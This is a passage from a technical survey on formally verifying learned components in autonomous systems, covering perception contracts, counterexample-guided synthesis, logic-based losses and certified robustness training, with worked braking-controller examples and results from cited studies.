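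The simulations with AlexNet then separated dangerous errors from harmless ones. The margin here is the smallest distance between the simulated car and the obstacle during the run, and it becomes negative when the car drives through the obstacle.

| Starting speed (mph) | Starting distance (m) | Margin (m) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | −24.60 | Collision |
| 27 | 45 | −23.86 | Collision |
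| 31 | 56 | −24.38 | Collision |
| 24 | 35 | 7.40 | Harmless error |
| 25 | 45 | 7.67 | Harmless error |
| 28 | 50 | 9.93 | Harmless error |

In the second of these cases, moving the obstacle to the side of the road, where AlexNet recognised it, raised the margin from −23.86 to 9.09. The search also found one error by Inception-v3 among many correct answers. It would have counted like any other error in a test-set score, but it had no effect on safety because the car was 4.88 metres away, where the system relies on the radar.

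A second study used a driving simulator and, instead of hypothetical detectors, a small network trained to recognise cows. The network classified 95% of its validation pictures correctly. Dreossi and colleagues searched for misclassified pictures by varying the cow's position, its rotation and the amount of red in the image, and most of the errors they found led to a collision.

The results apply to the modelled car, which seems to have poor brakes. A car braking at 8 metres per second squared from 25 miles per hour stops in about 8 metres, so the radar's 30 metres should have been plenty. With better brakes, the region of uncertainty would be smaller and the detector's task easier.

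The region can also leave out real dangers, because an always-wrong detector isn't necessarily the worst one. Suppose a car approaches a traffic island that it can pass on either side. It passes on the left with an always-right detector and on the right with an always-wrong one. If the detector changes its answer halfway, the car hits the island, although it would have been safe with either imaginary detector. Dreossi and colleagues suggest that the scheme could provide a proof for systems this complex if a verifier proved the two simplified systems safe and a systematic procedure covered the whole region in between, but they don't claim to have such a proof.

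### Contracts, and why perception strains them

Engineers who want a proof usually divide it with assume-guarantee contracts. A component's contract is a promise about its outputs that holds if its inputs meet stated assumptions. Let M₁ be the controller together with the physics of the car, M₂ the camera and the network, and P the requirement on the whole car. The simplest rule is then:

if M₁ satisfies P whenever M₂ satisfies A, and M₂ satisfies A, then M₁ ∥ M₂ satisfies P

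A is the assumption about perception that the rest of the car relies on. The braking formula above is an example, and the algebra that produced it proves the rule's first condition. One team can work on the brakes and another on the detector without either having to analyse the other's part.

Both halves of a brake controller's contract concern numbers that the controller receives or sends. The promise we want from a detector concerns the true distance to the obstacle, which isn't among its inputs. The detector receives pixels, and how they relate to distance depends on the camera, the light and the weather. The contract therefore has to cover all of these as well as the network, and nobody has an exact model of them. For this reason, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, call a formal proof of the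 rule's second condition infeasible. They concentrate on the first condition and use an algorithm to find the assumption A.

### Generating the assumption without the network

One example is TaxiNet, a 24-layer network that estimates from pictures of an airport taxiway how far an aeroplane is from the centre line and how far its heading deviates from the line. A controller uses the two estimates to steer. The aeroplane must stay within 8 metres of the line and keep its heading within 35 degrees of it.

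The algorithm analyses the controller and the aeroplane without the network. Its model has a finite number of states, for example three bands of position and three of heading, and allows the estimates to be arbitrarily wrong. The algorithm marks the states in which the aeroplane has broken a requirement, then works backwards to mark those from which no later estimate can prevent a violation. Finally, it forbids every estimate that leads into a marked state. The estimates that remain define the weakest assumption. In this model, the aeroplane is safe if and only if its perception system satisfies that assumption.

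The algorithm can also turn the assumption into rules for individual pictures. One rule applies when the aeroplane is more than 2.7 metres to the right of the line and heading more than 11.66 degrees further right. It allows the network to give the correct bands, to report the aeroplane as right of the line but heading straight, or to report it as near the line but heading right. The controller turns left in all three cases, so the two errors do no harm, although they would count as wrong if checked against a label. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest training networks against such relaxed rules but didn't try it. Their industrial partner was using the rules to help define requirements for the network.

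The method is fast on this example. With three position bands, the controller and aeroplane had 99 states, the assumption had seven, and the computation took less than a tenth of a second. With 101 bands, the controller and aeroplane had 92,709 states, the assumption had 301, and the computation took 82 seconds.

TaxiNet doesn't satisfy the assumption. Păsăreanu and colleagues measured its errors on 11,108 pictures, and the rates they give for one version imply that it breaks the rule just described about one time in four. They therefore propose a monitor that stops the aeroplane when the network violates the assumption. The true position isn't available during operation, so the monitor needs a stricter assumption that refers only to the estimates. With the monitor, the model satisfied both requirements, but the probability that the monitor would stop the aeroplane approached 1 as the taxiing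 time increased, more slowly for the more accurate of two networks.

### Learning a contract from data

Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois starts from the behaviour of the actual perception system as well as from the requirement. A perception contract M assigns to each true state x a set M(x) of permitted estimates. For an obstacle 40 metres away, M might permit any estimate between 37 and 42 metres. The contract has to meet two conditions:

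- Conformance: in every state and environment considered, the actual estimate lies in M(x).
- Correctness: the whole system meets its requirement whichever of the permitted estimates the controller receives.

The system is safe if, in every state it can reach, the perception system's estimates satisfy the contract and the controller can act safely on any estimate the contract permits. Loosening the contract makes the first condition easier to meet but the second harder. Any perception system satisfies a contract that permits every estimate, but no controller could work with such a contract. If the contract is very narrow, the real perception system will often violate it.

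Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, learn M from labelled samples. One regression predicts the typical estimate for each state, and a second predicts how wide a band around it must be to include a chosen share of the samples. A standard inequality limits the sampling error. If a share p̂ of n random samples lies within the contract, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true share is at least

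p̂ − √(−ln δ / 2n)

Getting within one percentage point with 99.9% confidence takes about 34,500 samples. Next, the algorithm computes all the states the system could reach under the contract. If some of them break the requirement, it divides the starting states into smaller sets, removes environments in which perception does badly, and learns a new contract. It stops when it has a correct contract or a set of starting states from which every run fails. Its output therefore includes the conditions under which the contract is supposed to hold.

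They applied this to a simulated aircraft that uses a camera to land, starting 2.3 kilometres from the touchdown point. The environment was defined by the brightness of the ambient light and the angle of the sun. After 12 rounds, the algorithm had a correct contract with a conformance of 92.4%. All 30 simulated landings in the remaining conditions met the requirement, while eight of ten in the discarded conditions failed. Surprisingly, some of the discarded conditions had nearly normal ambient light, because glare at certain sun angles hid the runway markings from the network. Sun at the same angles helped when the ambient light was low. For a drone flying through a series of gates, the contract reached a conformance of only 72.4%, but all 20 flights in the remaining conditions succeeded and 19 of 20 in the discarded conditions failed.

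These contracts are useful for finding safe operating conditions, but they don't prove that the aircraft lands safely. The theorem requires every estimate to lie within the contract, but even in the 30 successful landings, where conformance was 98.6%, about 14 estimates per landing fell outside it. One of those flights also left the set of states that the algorithm had computed as reachable. The remaining evidence is the simulations, and 30 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of almost 10%. Li and colleagues add that the conformance figure applies only if the conditions in use have the same distribution as the samples.

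The same gap appears when a contract is used while the car is driving. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) reverse the contract. They compute the set of true states that could have produced a given estimate, and the controller acts on the riskiest state in that set. If the camera's estimate is 40 metres but the true distance could be as low as 32, the car behaves as if it were 32. They tested this on simulated cruise control in various weather conditions and road scenarios. Of 45 scenarios in which the original system became unsafe, the correction made 33 safe and lengthened the drive by 2.8% on average. They think the other 12 may have failed because the reversed contract, learned from data, didn't always contain the true state.

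### ACAS Xu in closed loop

Even where engineers can write good component properties directly, those properties may not cover the behavior of the whole system. The properties written for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks concern one advisory at a time, for instance that the network must command a turn if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. They don't cover the closed loop, in which each advisory affects the aircraft's path and therefore the network's later inputs.

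Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that a drone following the compressed networks' advisories avoids collisions. To make the proof as easy as possible, they assumed that the sensors are perfect, the drone follows every advisory instantly, and the other aircraft flies straight at constant speed. A failure occurs when the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally while at the same altitude. They rounded positions, speeds and angles to a grid, so that they only had to run the networks on a finite number of inputs, and divided all possible failures into 1,267,200 groups. For each group, they calculated backwards, second by second, which earlier states could have led there, given the advisories the networks issue. If such a path reaches a state in which the aircraft are still out of the system's range, the system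 can fail.

The search usually found a failure in less than a minute, and the original networks, without the rounding, failed from the same starting points. In one case, the drone was moving away from the other aircraft's path until the system steered it back. In another, the advisory switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the other aircraft jumped from −π to π. Both angles mean directly behind the drone, but the network receives them as very different numbers. A property that covers only single advisories can't rule out unsafe sequences like these.

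Random simulation would probably have missed the most extreme cases. Bak and Tran ran 150 million simulations of encounters in which the aircraft were changing altitude relative to each other, and the fastest drone in any failure flew at 343 feet per second. Their backward search found a failure at 964 feet per second. They proved safety in 32 minutes for drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, but only for the version with rounded inputs.

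### Wrong environments and impossible requirements

Deriving the component's specification from the requirement on the whole system avoids the gap that Bak and Tran found, because the derivation includes the closed loop. But the derivation also includes every assumption about the loop. For example, the braking formula assumes a dry road. On a wet road with half the braking power, the limit at 20 metres per second rises from 30 metres to 55, so a detector that reliably reports obstacles at 40 metres satisfies the specification for dry roads but not the one for wet roads. A new controller also requires a new derivation, even if the detector has not changed.

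A derived specification may also be impossible to satisfy. Păsăreanu and colleagues note that their stricter assumption, which refers only to estimates, can be empty, meaning that no sequence of estimates guarantees safety. Their algorithm detects this automatically. No network can then meet the specification, so the engineers have to change the controller, the aeroplane or the requirement, or give the monitor another source of information about the true position.

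The braking formula ignores the camera, so it can't show when a specification is impossible because the image lacks the necessary information. In fog that hides everything beyond 40 metres, no detector can report a pedestrian at 61 metres, however long its developers train it. Developers can then use the formula only to limit the speed. On a dry road, v²/16 + 5 stays below 40 metres up to about 23 metres per second.

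## How does synthesis against a formal specification work?

Once engineers have a specification that some component can meet, they can try to generate the component from it. Deductive synthesis constructs a proof that a suitable program exists and extracts the program from the proof. Inductive synthesis searches for a program that fits a set of examples, much as machine learning does. In *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, Jha and Seshia (2015) study inductive synthesis in which the program must also satisfy a formal specification. They call this formal inductive synthesis. Within the verified AI programme, it is one possible route to learned components that are correct by construction.

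### Concepts, examples and the oracle

A brake controller with one unknown number is enough to illustrate the definitions. The car approaches a stationary obstacle and starts to brake when the gap is at most c·v metres, where v is the speed in metres per second and c is a whole number that the synthesis tool has to find. The brakes respond after 0.5 seconds and then slow the car by 6 metres per second squared. From speed v, the car therefore travels 0.5v metres before the brakes act and v²/12 metres afterwards. It avoids the obstacle if

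c·v ≥ 0.5v + v²/12

and the tool needs a c for which this is true at every whole-number speed up to 30 metres per second.

Jha and Seshia's definition has four parts:

- The concept class is the set of candidate programs. Here it contains one braking rule for each value of c.
- The domain of examples contains the individual behaviours that a program might have. Here an example is a pair (v, g), meaning that at speed v the car starts to brake at a gap of g metres. The theory treats a program as the set of its examples, so the rule c = 2 is the set {(1, 2), (2, 4), …, (30, 60)}.
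- The specification Φ is the set of correct programs. Usually there is a set of permitted examples, and a program is correct if all its examples are permitted. The pair (30, 60) is forbidden, because a car at 30 metres per second needs 90 metres, so c = 2 is incorrect.
- The oracle responds to queries about the examples and the specification. Its interface lists the types of query and response that it supports.

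The learner must find a program in the class that satisfies Φ, but it can access the examples and Φ only through the oracle. In practice, the oracle is often a verifier and sometimes a human user.

In each round of synthesis, the learner uses all the responses so far to produce a candidate program and a query, and the oracle responds. These methods, which Jha and Seshia call oracle-guided inductive synthesis, differ mainly in the queries they use. A membership query contains a single example, which the oracle labels as permitted or forbidden. For instance, the pair (20, 30) is forbidden because the car needs about 43 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. For a witness query, the oracle returns a permitted example. A counterexample query contains a whole candidate, and the oracle returns an example that proves it wrong, or nothing if it finds none. A correctness query is stronger because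 the oracle must either confirm that the candidate is correct or return a counterexample.

Some queries limit the use of the specification as far as possible, which helps when checking a program against it takes a lot of computation. With a distinguishing-input query, the oracle looks for a second program that fits the same examples as the candidate and an input on which the two programs differ. A membership query on that input then eliminates one of them. Once only one program fits the examples, a single correctness query is enough. Researchers have used this method to work out what deliberately obscured malware does.

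### The counterexample loop

The best-known member of the family is counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, or CEGIS. Solar-Lezama and colleagues introduced it for programs with blanks, called sketches, which an algorithm had to complete so that the result matched a reference program. "Brake when the gap is at most __ times the speed" is a sketch with one blank. The loop has three steps:

1. The learner finds a candidate that agrees with all the examples collected so far.
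2. The verifier searches for an input on which the candidate violates Φ.
3. If the verifier finds one, the learner adds it to the examples and returns to step 1. If the verifier proves that none exists, the candidate is the result.

*Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes synthesis as guessing a solution and then checking it, with each failed check informing the next guess. Separating guessing from checking makes the problem easier because the learner only has to handle a finite list of examples, while the specification Φ may cover infinitely many inputs.

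Like synthesis, machine learning produces a function from examples, but Jha and Seshia identify four differences. Machine learning traditionally searches a specialised class, such as linear functions, decision trees or neural networks of a particular form, whereas synthesis searches general programs, restricted mainly to keep the search manageable. Machine learning uses a specialised algorithm for each class, while synthesis tends to use general-purpose solvers, which look for values that satisfy logical constraints. Machine learning also tolerates wrong labels and some errors, because it minimises a loss function. Synthesis normally assumes that the labels are right, requires the program to fit every example, and adds a formal specification.

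The remaining difference, which Jha and Seshia consider particularly important, is that the designer of a synthesis tool also designs the oracle, and can therefore choose which of many possible counterexamples it returns. In machine learning, the examples usually come from a fixed collection, often at random, and any oracle is given as part of the problem.

### Small and large counterexamples in the braking example

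Suppose the oracle returns a speed at which the candidate fails, together with the distance the car needs at that speed. The learner starts with c = 1 and always chooses the smallest c that fits the responses so far. Without some such preference, it could choose c = 100, which is also safe but would make the car brake for an obstacle 3 kilometres away. In Jha and Seshia's theory, programs can also satisfy a specification in an uninteresting way. The theory excludes them with positive examples, which are permitted behaviours that the program must include.

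If the oracle returns the smallest violating speed, the loop runs as follows:

| Candidate | Smallest violating speed (m/s) | Gap at which the car brakes (m) | Distance needed (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 1 | 7 | 7 | 7.6 |
| c = 2 | 19 | 38 | 39.6 |
| c = 3 | None | – | – |

If the oracle instead returns the largest violating speed, it first returns 30 metres per second and 90 metres. The smallest c that fits is 3, and the loop ends at once.

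Both loops arrive at the same rule, one after two counterexamples and the other after one, so the choice of counterexample affects how quickly this learner converges. The example doesn't show that the choice affects which concepts a learner can find, because this learner reaches c = 3 after at most two counterexamples with any oracle that always finds a violation when there is one.

If the oracle searches only speeds up to 15 metres per second, it finds no violation for c = 2, and the loop ends. But at 30 metres per second, a car with c = 2 starts to brake 60 metres from the obstacle and hits it at about 19 metres per second.

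### Which oracles let a learner find more programs?

To compare oracles in general, Jha and Seshia use an infinite concept class and number the examples 0, 1, 2 and so on, for instance from the shortest simulated drive to the longest. The learner receives a stream of positive examples that eventually includes every permitted one, along with any counterexamples the oracle finds to the learner's candidates. The learner succeeds if its candidate becomes correct after finitely many responses and never changes again. It doesn't have to detect when this has happened.

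An oracle that always returns the smallest counterexample is exactly as powerful as one that returns an arbitrary counterexample. Suppose an arbitrary oracle returns example number 50. The learner can submit each member of its candidate below 50, in increasing order, as a program on its own. The first one that the oracle rejects is the smallest counterexample, and if it rejects none, the smallest is 50. This takes at most 50 extra queries and little memory, so the learner can do everything it would have done with the smallest-counterexample oracle. Conversely, a learner that works with any arbitrary oracle also works with the smallest-counterexample oracle, because an arbitrary oracle could have returned the smallest counterexample. Jha and Seshia mention the intuition that small counterexamples eliminate more candidates. In the braking example they eliminate fewer, and the theorem implies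 that they never let a learner find a program that it couldn't eventually find with arbitrary counterexamples.

Engineers often simulate a system only for as long as the longest run they know to be good. An oracle restricted in the same way returns a counterexample only if it is smaller than some positive example the learner has already received. For a learner with unlimited memory, this oracle is strictly weaker than one that can return any counterexample. It can't be stronger, because the learner could store all the positive examples and ignore the larger counterexamples itself.

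An example shows that the restricted oracle is weaker. Suppose the permitted examples are either all the numbers up to some limit or all numbers without a limit. If the limit is 10, every counterexample is larger than every positive example, so the restricted oracle never returns one. The learner receives the numbers from 0 to 10 and then nothing new, so it cannot tell whether 11 is forbidden or has not appeared yet. With an arbitrary oracle, the learner can submit "all numbers" as its candidate and will receive a counterexample if there is a limit. From then on, it can choose the largest positive example so far as the limit. Jha and Seshia's proof has a gap because it uses only the cases with a limit. In those cases the learner can succeed with the same choice and no counterexamples, so the proof must also include the unlimited case. The same example shows that an oracle restricted to counterexamples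 below a fixed size, like the search up to 15 metres per second, is also strictly weaker.

If the learner's memory is bounded, neither the arbitrary nor the restricted oracle is stronger than the other. The example with the limit still defeats the restricted oracle, but Jha and Seshia construct another family of programs for which only the restricted oracle works. The learner has to discard most of its positive examples, but the restricted oracle's responses still depend on them. If the learner submits a number that is forbidden in every program of the class, the restricted oracle returns it as a counterexample exactly when some earlier positive example was larger. By submitting larger and larger numbers of this kind, the learner finds an upper limit on all the examples it has discarded, and it can then check the numbers below that limit one at a time. An arbitrary oracle always rejects the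 forbidden number, so its response contains no information about the earlier examples.

### How many counterexamples does a finite class need?

Termination is easy to guarantee for a finite concept class, because the learner can simply try one candidate after another. The number of examples it needs is harder to determine. Jha and Seshia relate it to the teaching dimension, a quantity that Goldman and Kearns studied in machine learning theory. A helpful teacher who knows the right concept chooses examples that identify it as quickly as possible. The teaching dimension is the number of examples that the teacher needs for the hardest concept in the class C:

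TD(C) = max over c in C of (the smallest number of labelled examples that fit c and no other concept)

If only one concept in the class is correct, the loop needs at least TD(C) examples in the worst case. Otherwise the teacher could use the loop's examples as a shorter lesson.

This lower bound can be large. Suppose a class contains 31 speed monitors, of which 30 each raise an alarm at a different one of 30 speeds and one never raises an alarm. One example identifies the monitor that raises an alarm at 12 metres per second. Identifying the silent monitor takes 30 examples, one for each speed, because the alarm could be at any speed the teacher leaves out. The teaching dimension is therefore 30, one less than the number of concepts, which Goldman and Kearns proved is the maximum for any class. The bound doesn't apply to the braking rule, because every c from 3 upwards is correct and the loop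 can stop without identifying a particular one.

Solving a finite synthesis problem with the fewest possible queries is also NP-hard. Each counterexample eliminates some of the wrong candidates, and the aim is to eliminate all of them with as few counterexamples as possible. This is the set-cover problem, an NP-hard problem in which a collection of items must be covered with as few of the available sets as possible. The proof applies to every oracle that supports correctness queries and extends to some that use distinguishing inputs instead. The result concerns only the minimum, so a tool can use more queries than necessary and still be fast, as both versions of the braking loop are.

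### What changes when the learner trains a neural network?

The learner in CEGIS can also be a training algorithm. Step 1 then trains a neural network on the counterexamples, and most of what makes the loop reliable for small programs no longer applies.

The concept class is effectively infinite. There are finitely many networks with 60 million 32-bit parameters, but their number has more than 500 million digits, so no learner can try them one by one. The inputs are also usually continuous, whereas the termination results for program synthesis cover only finite input domains, as Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023) point out in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*.

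They study a version of the loop that repairs a trained network. In each round, the learner minimises a cost J(θ), such as the training error, subject to the constraint that the network with parameters θ satisfies the specification at every counterexample so far. The verifier then finds the input with the worst violation. Whether this loop must end depends on the model and the inputs:

| Case | Is termination guaranteed? |
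|---|---|
| Linear model, linear specification | Yes |
| Single neuron, linear specification | Yes |
| Neural network, bounded inputs | Unknown |
| Neural network, unbounded inputs | No |
| Any model, with arbitrary instead of worst counterexamples | No |

For linear models, the worst violation is always at a corner of the input region. The region has finitely many corners, so the verifier eventually runs out of new counterexamples. For a larger network, the worst input can be anywhere in the region, and it can move whenever the parameters change.

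A one-parameter model proves the last row. Suppose θ must be at least as large as every x between 0 and 1, and the learner always chooses the smallest θ that fits the counterexamples. If the verifier returns the worst violation, it returns x = 1, and the loop ends with θ = 1. If it returns arbitrary violations, they could be 1/6, 1/4, 3/10, 1/3 and so on, which approach 1/2 but never reach it, so the loop never ends. A poor choice of counterexample added one round in the braking example, but with continuous inputs it can prevent the loop from ending. Jha and Seshia's theorem that minimal and arbitrary counterexamples are equally powerful doesn't rule this out, because its proof assumes that there are only finitely many examples below any given one.

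This theoretical problem did not show up in Boetius and colleagues' experiments. For the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks and a network that classifies handwritten digits, repair was usually faster with a verifier that stopped at the first counterexample. Finding the worst counterexample often reduced the number of rounds, but each round took longer. A falsifier was about ten times faster still at finding counterexamples for the digit network, although the loop then needed a verifier to finish.

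The termination proofs also assume that the learner satisfies the specification at every counterexample it has collected. Gradient descent, the usual training method, only reduces an average error, so it can stop while the learner still violates the specification at some counterexamples. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) reports that without a good starting point, counterexamples accumulate during training and cause training to fail.

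In *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification*, Preciado (2026) proves that a synthesis loop would terminate if its learner were ideal. The loop searches for a certificate that nearby trajectories of a system converge. Its verifier checks each candidate on a finite grid of N points, requiring a margin at each point to cover the gaps between them. If the learner always achieved a sufficient margin at every point collected so far, each rejection would add a new grid point to the data, so the loop would end after at most N additions. The learner in the experiments runs a fixed number of gradient steps, so the proof doesn't apply to it.

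Preciado also describes how training can stall at a correct solution. Suppose the verifier requires a margin of 0.3 at each grid point, but training requires only 0.1. A candidate with a margin of 0.2 everywhere is correct and has zero training error, so gradient descent leaves it unchanged, and the verifier rejects it in every round. One remedy is to set the training margin above the verifier's current requirement, but retraining changes that requirement, and in matched experiments the remedy didn't increase the number of certified results within the available budgets. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024) identifies a related weakness in CEGIS, which trains on individual counterexamples without accounting for the bounds that the verifier later has to compute. A network can therefore perform well on every counterexample and still be hard to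 verify.

The oracle requires a lot of computation. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes a typical sequence for one widely applicable tool. The tool first runs a gradient-based search for a counterexample. If that fails, it computes guaranteed bounds on the network's output over the whole input region. If these bounds are too loose, it divides the region into smaller and smaller boxes until the bounds on each box are tight enough. If the time limit expires first, the result is inconclusive, so the loop can't stop with a proof and the learner has no new counterexample to train on.

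One suggestion in the verified AI programme is to use a falsifier as the oracle for the braking car's obstacle detector, so that the learner would train on detector failures that endanger the whole car. This loop can improve the detector, but it can't produce a proof.

The same limitation applies when the learner is a language model that writes code. In *Self-evolving network verifiers* (2026), a language model revises a program that analyses computer networks until the program agrees with an oracle on every test scenario. This certifies the program only on those scenarios, so a second component keeps generating new ones. *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (2026) reports that language models were substantially better at inferring regular expressions, which are formal patterns for strings of text, when they received counterexamples from a verifier. The neural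 network is only the learner in that case, and the product is a short formal expression that is far easier to verify than a network.

Despite these problems, if the loop stops because a sound verifier (one that never accepts an incorrect candidate) has accepted the result, then the result satisfies Φ in the environment model E. Poor training or badly chosen counterexamples can delay the loop or keep it from stopping, but they don't affect this guarantee. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (2024) notes that repair with a verifier is certain to produce a safe control policy if it terminates, but that it may not terminate. Boetius and colleagues prove that the repaired model is also optimal, at least locally, if the learner solved its minimisation problem in the last round. The model then minimises the learner's objective among the models that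 satisfy the specification at the counterexamples, a set that includes every model that satisfies it everywhere.

For the braking rule, the guarantee covers the inequality with its stated delay and deceleration. At 30 metres per second, c = 3 makes the car brake at exactly the 90 metres it needs, with no margin for error in the delay or deceleration. If an engineer halves the deceleration to allow for a wet road and reruns the loop, the loop returns c = 6.

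## Can training produce a network that provably meets its specification?

A counterexample loop ends with a guarantee only if a verifier eventually accepts the network, so training has to produce a network that the verifier can accept. Many training methods penalise violations of the specification, which encourages the network to meet it but doesn't guarantee that it will. A guarantee requires either a proof that the finished network meets the specification or a design that ensures it does, whatever values training gives the parameters.

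### Losses built from logic

A logic-based loss is the usual training error plus a term that measures how badly the network's outputs violate a formula. DL2, which Fischer and colleagues introduced in 2019, builds this term by turning a ≤ b into max(0, a − b), "and" into a sum, and "or" into a product. The term is zero if the formula is true and positive otherwise.

Suppose a network controls the brakes in the running example. At 20 metres per second with an obstacle 40 metres ahead, the car needs a deceleration b of at least 5.7 metres per second squared to stop 5 metres short, and the brakes can't deliver more than 8. The requirement becomes

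max(0, 5.7 − b) + max(0, b − 8)

If the network outputs b = 4, the logical term is 1.7, and training increases b to reduce it. But the ordinary loss pulls b toward the labels. If the recorded drivers braked at 4 in this situation, the ordinary loss is (b − 4)², and the logical term is multiplied by a factor λ, then the total loss is smallest at b = 4 + λ/2. With λ = 1, even perfect training ends at b = 4.5, so the car needs 44 metres to stop and hits the obstacle. Setting λ to 3.4 or more fixes this situation, but the requirement covers all inputs, and training evaluates the term at only finitely many.

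Semantic loss, an older method, treats the outputs as probabilities and computes the probability that they satisfy the formula. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. Suppose the formula is "if there is a pedestrian, brake", and the network gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.6 and "brake" 0.7. The formula fails only if there is a pedestrian and the car doesn't brake, so it holds with probability 1 − 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.82. Training can raise this probability by making "brake" more likely or by making "pedestrian" less likely, and the second route is the opposite of what the engineer wanted. Researchers call the second route shortcut satisfaction. Semantic loss also takes a lot of computation, because it implicitly enumerates every way of satisfying the formula. *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction* (2024) found it intractable in three of the four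 tasks it studied.

Later work on differentiable logics, the general name for such translations, varies how "and" and "if" are translated. If "and" becomes the minimum of two truth values, only the part with the lower value receives a training signal. If it becomes their product, the signal for each part is proportional to the truth value of the other, and almost vanishes when both are low. DL2's sum avoids both problems. *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (2023) tests DL2 against several fuzzy logics on three image collections. The experiment left out 90% of the training data in one collection, half in another and 10% in the third, to create situations in which logic could improve on learning from data alone.

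Whichever translation the developer chooses, only a verifier can determine whether the training worked. In *SpecRepair*, Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues (2021) retrained networks with DL2 and then ran a verifier on them. The verifier confirmed the required property in three of 36 cases for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, ten of 100 for a network that reads handwritten digits, and all 100 for a network that classifies small colour photographs.

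### Training against the worst case

Certified training aims to produce networks that a verifier can prove robust. It almost always targets local robustness, whatever the merits of that property as a specification. For a picture x with a known label, the quantity to reduce is the worst-case loss:

L*(x) = max over all x′ within ε of x of L(f(x′), label)

Computing the worst-case loss within ε exactly is NP-hard, so training methods estimate it from below or from above (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*). Adversarial training attacks the network and trains on the worst picture the attack finds. There may be a worse picture, so the estimate is a lower bound. Certified training computes an upper bound, which the loss cannot exceed for any picture within ε.

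The simplest way to get such a number is interval bound propagation. It starts with a lower and an upper limit for each input and computes limits for each neuron, layer by layer. If a neuron computes z = Σ wᵢxᵢ + c, and each xᵢ lies between lᵢ and uᵢ, then the smallest possible z is at least

Σ wᵢlᵢ (over positive wᵢ) + Σ wᵢuᵢ (over negative wᵢ) + c

and exchanging l and u gives the upper limit. The function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which most of these networks apply after each sum, replaces a negative limit with zero. At the last layer, if the lower limit for the score of the right label exceeds the upper limits for all the others, no picture within ε can change the answer.

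A network with two inputs shows what this method loses. Let x₁ lie between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3, and let

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The sum x₁ + x₂ lies in [0.5, 0.9] and the difference x₁ − x₂ in [0.1, 0.5]. Interval arithmetic therefore puts y between 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. But the sum and the difference are always positive here, so y = 2x₂, and its true range is [0.2, 0.6]. The requirement y ≥ 0.1 holds, but interval arithmetic can't prove it. Its lower limit of 0 is too low because it combines a sum computed with x₁ = 0.4 and a difference computed with x₁ = 0.6, and x₁ can't have both values at once.

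Now let y be the lead of the right label's score over the only other label. The standard loss is then ln(1 + e^(−y)), and the estimates compare as follows:

| What the loss uses | y | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| The original input, (0.5, 0.2) | 0.4 | 0.51 |
| An attack that gets as far as x₂ = 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| The true worst case | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| Interval bounds | 0 | 0.69 |

### Why looser bounds can train better

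A tool can compute tighter bounds by keeping each neuron's value as a formula in x₁ and x₂ instead of a pair of numbers. Here it finds y = 2x₂ and the exact range. Melis and colleagues report that training methods using tighter bounds have consistently done worse than those using intervals, although one would expect the opposite.

They cite two explanations. Jovanović and colleagues found that a small change in the parameters can make a tighter bound jump, which makes the loss discontinuous and harder to optimise. Mao and colleagues found that training with intervals produces networks on which intervals are accurate. The example shows how this can happen. The network y = 2·ReLU(x₂) computes the same output as the one above for every input in the region, but intervals give its exact output range, [0.2, 0.6]. The interval loss is 0.69 for the original network and 0.60 for the new one, so training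 with it favours removing the cancellation between the two neurons. With an exact bound, the loss is 0.60 for both networks, so training favours neither.

Cancellation is useful, though, and a network that avoids it everywhere classifies less accurately. The best recent methods therefore mix the two estimates:

(1 − α) × (loss under attack) + α × (loss from intervals)

With α = 0.5, the mixture in the example is 0.62. Such a mixture can be above or below the true worst case, so a low value does not prove the requirement. After training, a verifier that has enough compute to split the region can prove it. If the verifier divides the range of x₁ into [0.4, 0.5] and [0.5, 0.6] and applies intervals to each half, the lower limit for y is 0.1 in both, which proves the requirement.

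AD-CERT, the method of Melis and colleagues, changes the attack half of the mixture. It first trains a "teacher" network on attacks alone, then trains a second network of the same design to match the teacher's output for the clean picture, even when an attack has altered it. Training on labels always rewards a larger lead in score for the right label, whereas the teacher's output sets a finite target. If the teacher gives the right label 90% and one alternative 10%, the second network should aim for a lead of ln 9, or about 2.2, and no larger. Melis and colleagues suggest that this makes the loss smoother.

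### The cost in accuracy

Researchers usually compare these methods on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. A radius of 2/255 allows each colour value to shift by up to two of its 255 brightness steps. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no change within the radius alters the answer. The figures below come from Melis and colleagues, except those for MTL-IBP, a mixed method. The MTL-IBP figures are for newly trained networks and come from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

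| Training method | Radius | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks only (the teacher) | 2/255 | 88.7% | about 0% |
| Intervals only | 2/255 | 67.5% | 56.0% |
| AD-CERT | 2/255 | 79.2% | 65.1% |
| MTL-IBP | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| MTL-IBP, wider network | 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% |
| Attacks only (the teacher) | 8/255 | 73.6% | about 0% |
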